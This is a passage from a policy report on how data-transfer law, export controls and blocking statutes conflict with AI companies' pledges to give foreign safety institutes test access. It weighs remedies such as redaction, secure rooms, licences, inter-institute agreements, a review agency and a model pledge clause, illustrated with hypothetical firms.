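**Redaction** works well for studying how the model failed, but in a misuse investigation, deleting names and accounts also deletes the links between attackers. Rowan could preserve those links by replacing each identity with a code that stays the same throughout the file, though Chinese and European law generally still treat the data as personal if someone can reverse the code. Free text also needs careful checking, since users mention their employers, streets and relatives.

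**Aggregate figures** cause the fewest legal problems, and in New Delhi companies promised to publish them about the use of their systems. However, the institute has to trust the company's counting and can't look for a failure that nobody thought to count. Approval may also be slow. *China's AI firms hit fragmented global rules as overseas expansion gathers pace* reports that, according to Chinese AI executives, approval takes a long time even for anonymised or aggregated data. The executives want faster procedures and were describing product launches, so this is only indirect evidence about safety work.

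With a **secure room inside the country**, the full file stays where it is. The foreign institute sends its questions or analysis software, a local evaluator runs them, and only checked results leave. The institute can examine every conversation this way, including the rare ones, but each new question may take days. The institute also can't be sure the company put the whole file in the room. Letting the institute choose the evaluator would reduce that doubt.

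**Sending the tester to the data** gives the best view of the evidence, because investigators can read the originals, follow unexpected leads and question the company's staff. But it is the slowest and most expensive option, and suits a major incident better than a routine test. American audit inspectors accepted a similar arrangement in Hong Kong.

The American rule treats a Chinese resident as a US person during a visit to the United States, unless the government has designated that person individually. But a company that arranges the visit so that the person can carry bulk data back to China is illegally evading the rule. The visitor should leave with findings that the company has checked, and no copy of the records.

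Rowan could sensibly start with a redacted sample and a set of counts. If these suggest a rare, serious harm or a link between attackers in different countries, it should arrange a visit or a secure room.

### When data law is an excuse

Data law rarely justifies withholding an ordinary safety evaluation, because scores, testers' own prompts and descriptions of safeguards normally contain no personal information. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) notes that China allows ordinary data to leave freely. Neither the GDPR nor the American bulk-data rule covers data that doesn't concern people. Data law is also a poor excuse for missing a first incident report, since the company can describe the harm without naming the users.

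Transfer restrictions are a real obstacle when the restricted details are the evidence. A Chinese developer can't solve this by anonymising a test that regulators have classified as important data, because the sensitive part is the weakness the test describes. An investigator looking for a criminal group needs identities, and a sample of the data may not include the group's accounts. A Chinese security assessment may also finish weeks after the investigation needed the file.

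If a company says data law prevents it from sharing conversations with the institute, an outside judge can ask what else it sends abroad. A company that routinely transfers the same conversations to a foreign parent company or contractor to improve its product has already found a legal route for at least some transfers. Sending them to the institute may require separate approval, because the recipient and purpose are different, but the company should be able to show that it applied for that approval and offered a smaller or redacted file. If it did neither, it has little basis for blaming data law.

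## What a company or government can do about a conflict

A company that faces a real legal obstacle to a safety pledge has six main remedies. It would normally try them in this order, because the later ones cost more and are harder to reverse:

1. keep the part of the pledge that is lawful;
2. apply for a licence, ideally a standing one for named testers;
3. ask the home government to pass the information on;
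4. challenge the order in court;
5. announce that it is not keeping the pledge, and why;
6. withdraw from the pledge or leave the market.

Governments have further options, because they can change the law or make agreements with each other.

### What a company can try

To keep the lawful part of a pledge, as the OECD's conflict rule calls for, the company needs a way to separate what the order forbids from what it permits. This usually takes staff time and makes the test less informative. The remedy fails if the company can't make the separation in time, as when Anthropic had 90 minutes to tell foreign users from American ones. It also fails if the recipient needed the forbidden part. For example, a report on hacking tests that omits every successful attack could mislead readers more than no report at all.

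A licence for a single test may arrive after the model's release. A standing authorisation would avoid this by letting named testers use each new model without applying again. The company would have to list the institutes, their staff's citizenships and places of work, the form of access, and safeguards such as logging. American export licences normally last four years, and models change much faster, so the authorisation should cover a class of models. The exemption of 26 June is a precedent for approving recipients by name.

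In return, officials see the company's testing plans and can revoke their approval at any time. They may also refuse approval, especially under a provision with a presumption of denial. The Federation of American Scientists objects that there are no established criteria for the "trusted partners" in Executive Order 14409, who might otherwise seem a natural group to approve. It wants the standards agency NIST, which houses CAISI, to publish some. If the criteria admitted foreigners, an institute such as UK AISI could at least see whether it qualified.

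If the company is not allowed to send information abroad, its home government may be able to send it. This requires a willing official and a secure channel. Britain and Canada plan to use a Five Eyes channel for sensitive reports, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The Five Eyes is an intelligence partnership between those two countries, the United States, Australia and New Zealand. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy proposals, recommends similar channels for information about models' capabilities and risks.

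The American government may soon have more information to share. On 9 October, President Trump's AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would add confidential quarterly reports on how far developers have automated AI research.

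The company loses control over what the foreign recipient learns and when. The remedy fails if the home government withholds the information, and that government may brief only its close allies. The company should ask for written confirmation that the message arrived, since otherwise it can't show that it kept its promise.

A lawsuit needs a plaintiff who is harmed by the order and willing to antagonise the government. Legion LegalTech told the court in June that losing Fable 5 was making it less viable as a business (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Legion also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance.

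Two features of American law make such cases difficult. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of agencies, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. A court will also normally dismiss a case once the government withdraws the order. Courts make an exception for orders that end too quickly to litigate and are likely to affect the same plaintiff again. Anthropic could have argued for this exception more easily than its customer could. A lawsuit will rarely save a particular test, but it may settle the law for the next model.

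A company can publicly announce that it isn't keeping a promise as long as it is free to speak, and it can combine the announcement with any of the other remedies. The announcement should name the promise, the model, the legal obstacle, the substitute measure and a review date. It reduces the risk of a deception claim, because customers no longer rely on a promise the company isn't keeping. It may annoy officials or show attackers where testing was thin. It fails if the legal order is secret or the wording is too vague to use. For example, if the announcement says only "for legal reasons", a foreign institute doesn't know which government its ministers should lobby.

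Withdrawing from the whole pledge is the last resort, because dropping one promise is nearly always enough and leaving would also end promises that the law doesn't obstruct. The Seoul text has no withdrawal procedure, so a company would announce that it was leaving. Withdrawal wouldn't cancel any duties under California's SB 53 or the EU AI Act.

A company can avoid future legal duties in a foreign market by leaving it, as Google left mainland China's search market in 2010. The company gives up its revenue there, and the foreign regulator loses most of its influence over it. Leaving doesn't free the company from the laws of its home country, where most of the obstacles of 2026 arose.

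### Agreements between testing institutes

Britain and the United States signed an agreement between their AI institutes on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluation, test at least one publicly accessible model together and explore staff exchanges. They would share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". The agreement therefore does not override the laws that cause conflicts, or any confidentiality terms in a developer's contract with either institute.

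It did not prevent the White House's request of September 2026. UK AISI regained access after 17 days, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) concludes that the institute can no longer take that access for granted. Parliament would have to pass a law before UK AISI could compel developers to share models. Such a law would strengthen the institute's position, but it would create a true conflict with US law whenever Washington prohibited the access.

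The International Network of AI Safety Institutes dates from November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In their mission statement, the members planned to share results from domestic evaluations only "as appropriate".

In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. They now concentrate on how to measure AI systems. One joint exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources,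 lists every member except the United States among the participants.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). It covers how to choose benchmarks, record test settings, draw out a model's full abilities and keep logs. If an American evaluator has to replace UK AISI, British officials can use shared methods like these to judge whether it measured the same thing. The guidance doesn't give any institute access to a model.

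Institutes also worry about leaking dangerous details to each other and to the public. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises work in which Canada's institute recommends "selective disclosure", where evaluators publish their aims and methods but withhold hazardous datasets and techniques for defeating safeguards. This is sensible, but another institute may need the withheld material to repeat the test.

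### Licence exceptions and mutual recognition

American export rules already allow some exports to agencies of friendly governments without a license, but this exemption does not apply under § 744.22. The Bureau of Industry and Security could add an exemption for hosted access by named allied institutes, with conditions on logging, security and sharing results. The exemption would have to cover "is informed" letters expressly, or the next letter could override it.

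Dangerous capabilities could still leak, but with hosted access the developer can close the account if something goes wrong. If the US government wants to test first, it can write a fixed period of earlier access into the exemption.

Under mutual recognition, one government accepts another's test results instead of running its own test, so only the results would cross the border. Rasser proposes that the network's members start by recognising each other's security evaluations, then agree on common test standards, and eventually align their export controls. The proposal would also bring in India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Allies would gain some insight into the American models they depend on, and developers would avoid repeating similar reviews in each country.

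It seems better for governments to agree on common standards before recognizing foreign test results, because a government can't sensibly accept a result until it knows what the test measured. Britain and Canada are starting with standards, which they hope will make recognition possible.

Sovereignty is a harder problem. After the June order, Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wrote in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that other countries could build on American models they might lose at any time or choose weaker alternatives, many of them Chinese. He expects that some may prefer "AI sovereignty over serfdom". Also relying on American test results would deepen that dependence, and a foreign government would learn little from those results about which of its own hospitals or power plants a model could attack. It could reasonably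 recognise routine American tests but insist on running its own for hacking and biological dangers.

### A review body with deadlines and appeals

Several proposals from 2026 would replace improvised American orders with a legal procedure. Rasser, of the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, wants Congress to create an independent agency with CAISI as its technical core. The agency would review frontier models for 30 days before release and publish unclassified findings. If someone reported an acute danger, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim. It could then impose a temporary order, but would have to justify it in writing within 30 days. An order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline, and developers could appeal to the courts.

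The agency could also use milder remedies than shutting a model down. A narrow flaw in the safeguards might require only a repair and monitoring, while a more serious one could justify limiting access. In June, Anthropic's account of the flaw in Fable 5 would have supported a repair, while David Sacks's account would have supported a temporary restriction. The agency would at least have had to decide between the two accounts and give reasons.

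Sexton's *Check Before Launch* also calls for mandatory vetting before release. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposes a national framework that builds on state safety laws, with CAISI as the main federal institution. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) replied that the obligations OpenAI lists are a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites.

A government needs enough staff and money to address a conflict. Rasser reports that CAISI has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million since 2024, and cites an estimate that it needs about $84 million a year. In July, ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reported that the Senate Commerce Committee planned to consider frontier AI legislation within weeks.

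Critics usually object that the industry would capture such an agency. Rasser replies that the June order already looked like capture, because it came after a competitor reported privately to a cabinet secretary. To guard against capture, the proposal includes fixed terms for the agency's leaders, limits on moving between the agency and industry, public funding instead of industry fees, and several competing outside evaluators.

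The comparison with June is persuasive, but competition between evaluators could make capture worse. If developers choose and pay their evaluators, a lenient firm will attract more business, so the agency should assign the evaluators.

The proposal also leaves room for informal pressure. A White House official could still phone a developer and ask it to keep a model from British testers. Congress could require officials to make such requests in writing through the agency, with an end date. It could also give allied institutes a right to comment and let them test during the same 30 days, because otherwise the law might make the American head start permanent.

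### How blocking statutes can trap a company

A government can also respond to a foreign order by forbidding companies to obey it. The EU adopted its blocking statute in 1996, in response to American sanctions on countries such as Cuba and Iran. Under Article 4, EU authorities don't recognise foreign rulings that enforce the laws listed in the statute's annex, as Willkie's *European Court of Justice issues judgment interpreting EU Blocking Statute* (2022) explains. Article 5 forbids EU companies to comply with those laws unless the European Commission authorises it. Europe and the United States settled their dispute politically, and the statute lay dormant until Trump restored sanctions on Iran in 2018.

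That year the United States put Bank Melli Iran back on its sanctions list. Telekom Deutschland, which supplied the bank's Hamburg branch with telephone and internet services, ended all its contracts with the bank early. It gave no reasons and didn't seek the Commission's authorisation, according to Elvinger Hoss' *Foreign sanctions*. Its parent company earned about half its turnover in the United States, so American penalties could have cost the group a great deal.

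The bank sued in Germany, arguing that the terminations violated Article 5 and were therefore invalid under the German Civil Code, according to Linklaters' *The CJEU rules on the interpretation of Article 5*. The Hamburg appeals court doubted that the statute protected companies adequately. It thought that the Commission rarely grants authorisations and that a risk of economic loss isn't enough to obtain one, according to Lupicinio's *Judgment of the Court of Justice on Case C-124/20*.

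In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 5 of the EU blocking statute applies even if no American authority has ordered a company to do anything. A company may still end a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that it was complying with a law listed in the statute, it must prove that it had a different motive. If it cannot, the national court can annul the termination after weighing the statute's aims against the company's likely losses. The court should also consider whether the company asked for authorisation, which Telekom had not done.

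The annex covers only American laws on Cuba and Iran, so the statute doesn't currently affect access to AI models. Suppose the Commission added US export controls on AI, and Alder received another letter like Anthropic's. Alder's Irish subsidiary could break American law by continuing to serve European testers, or break EU law by cutting them off. The testers would gain nothing, because the model is on servers in California and the statute doesn't bind the American parent. The EU might gain something to trade in negotiations, but the subsidiary would face the legal risk.

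China has a similar trap. Its commerce ministry has been able to forbid compliance with foreign laws since 2021, but issued its first blocking order only on 2 May 2026, against American sanctions on five Chinese oil refineries. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026) describes the conflict between the order and the sanctions for banks that operate in both countries. It also reports that Haiyue, a Chinese energy company, had sued the Chinese subsidiaries of two American banks for about $40 million because the banks had held up its payment under US sanctions.

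Decree 835, which China issued in April 2026, covers more than sanctions. According to Xinhua's *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), the justice ministry can declare a foreign measure an improper use of jurisdiction, and nobody may then carry it out or help others do so. By August the ministry had used this power twice, both times against EU demands for information in subsidy investigations. CMS's *State Council Decree 835* notes that the second declaration, about the retailer JD.com, restricted the flow of information from China but didn't try to stop the investigation.

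In *New rules on supply chain security and measures to counter extraterritorial jurisdiction*, Roberts, Zhang and Ke (2026) expect other foreign regulators' demands for data in China to carry the same risk. A request from the EU AI Office for a Chinese developer's test results would be one such demand. The developer already needs approval under the Data Security Law, and a declaration would also expose it to lawsuits from Chinese companies harmed by its answer. A foreign evaluator that helped the office could end up on China's new "Malicious Entity List" and lose access to Chinese data and business partners.

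Chinese citizens and organisations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, can apply for an exemption. Foreign companies themselves apparently cannot, although the ban covers them too, according to Debevoise's *China’s New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026). As of August, nobody had published an example of a successful application. The European Chamber of Commerce in China complained of "vague language and wide discretion", the South China Morning Post reported in *How China is reinforcing its legal shield against foreign pressure*.

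The decree is less worrying for safety pledges because it targets measures by foreign states. A Chinese developer that voluntarily shares a test report with UK AISI probably isn't carrying out such a measure. Article 4 also allows governments to settle competing claims by treaty or consultation, much as they did in the 2022 audit dispute.

### A model clause for future pledges

The Seoul text has no clause on legal prohibitions, and a future pledge should include one. For commercial contracts, White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* recommends reviewing exceptions for local law and procedures for referring conflicts to senior staff. It also suggests limiting the exceptions. A clause for a safety pledge could read:

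1. If a law or binding order prevents us from keeping a promise, we will keep it as far as the law allows and use the closest lawful substitute. If we needed the missing step to show that a risk was acceptable, we will not release the model until we have completed an equivalent step.
2. Within three working days, we will notify the testers, regulators or companies that were relying on the promise.
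3. Within 30 days, we will publish which promise we are not keeping, for which model, what prevents us and what we are doing instead. If the law forbids part of this notice, we will publish the rest now and the missing part when we lawfully can.
4. We will review the matter at least every 90 days. Before each review, we will ask the responsible authority to lift or narrow the restriction.
5. An official's request is not a binding order. If we follow one, we will announce a change in our practice.

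The ban on release in the first paragraph matters most. Without it, a company could benefit from a law that prohibits a test, because skipping the test would bring its model to market sooner. The 30 days match California's deadline for publishing changes to a safety framework. A large Californian developer that puts the clause in its framework would make the clause's deadlines legally binding.

### The clause under a public and a secret order

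Suppose Alder adopts the clause and promises that UK AISI will test every frontier model for biological dangers before release. Six weeks before a launch, the US government forbids foreign access to the new model without a licence. In one version of this case the order is public, and in the other Alder is forbidden to reveal that it exists.

| Duty under the clause | Public order | Secret order |
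|---|---|---|
| Keep what it can | American testers take over; Alder applies for a licence for UK AISI | The same, but Alder can't tell the testers why |
| Notify | UK AISI learns of the order within three working days | Alder can say at most that the test will not go ahead |
| Explain | Alder publishes the reason and the substitute | Alder can list the testers who took part, but not the reason for the change |
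| Review | Alder asks the department to approve UK AISI | Alder asks privately for an end date or permission to inform UK AISI |

Under the public order, the clause works fairly well until Alder has to decide whether the American tests are equivalent. Alder has a strong reason to decide that they are, because its launch is six weeks away, so an independent evaluator or a committee of the board should decide instead. The 90-day review is also too late, as it would fall about seven weeks after the planned launch. For testing before release, Alder should hold the first review before it launches the model, though the department would still have no duty to reply.

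Most of the clause doesn't work under the secret order. Alder can't invoke it publicly without revealing the order, so UK AISI can't tell whether the law stopped the test or Alder changed its mind. A dishonest company could exploit this by staying silent and letting others assume it was under a secret order. Alder also must not invent a commercial reason, because a false explanation could be deceptive in a way that silence may not be.

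Alder can still hold the model back without explaining why, challenge the order in a closed court and ask the US government to brief Britain. If the government agreed, a cleared assessor could count how often secret orders prevent companies from keeping their promises, and publish the total a year later as a range. A more reliable remedy would be for Congress to require officials to justify each secrecy order again after a fixed period, as it did for the FBI's letters in 2015.
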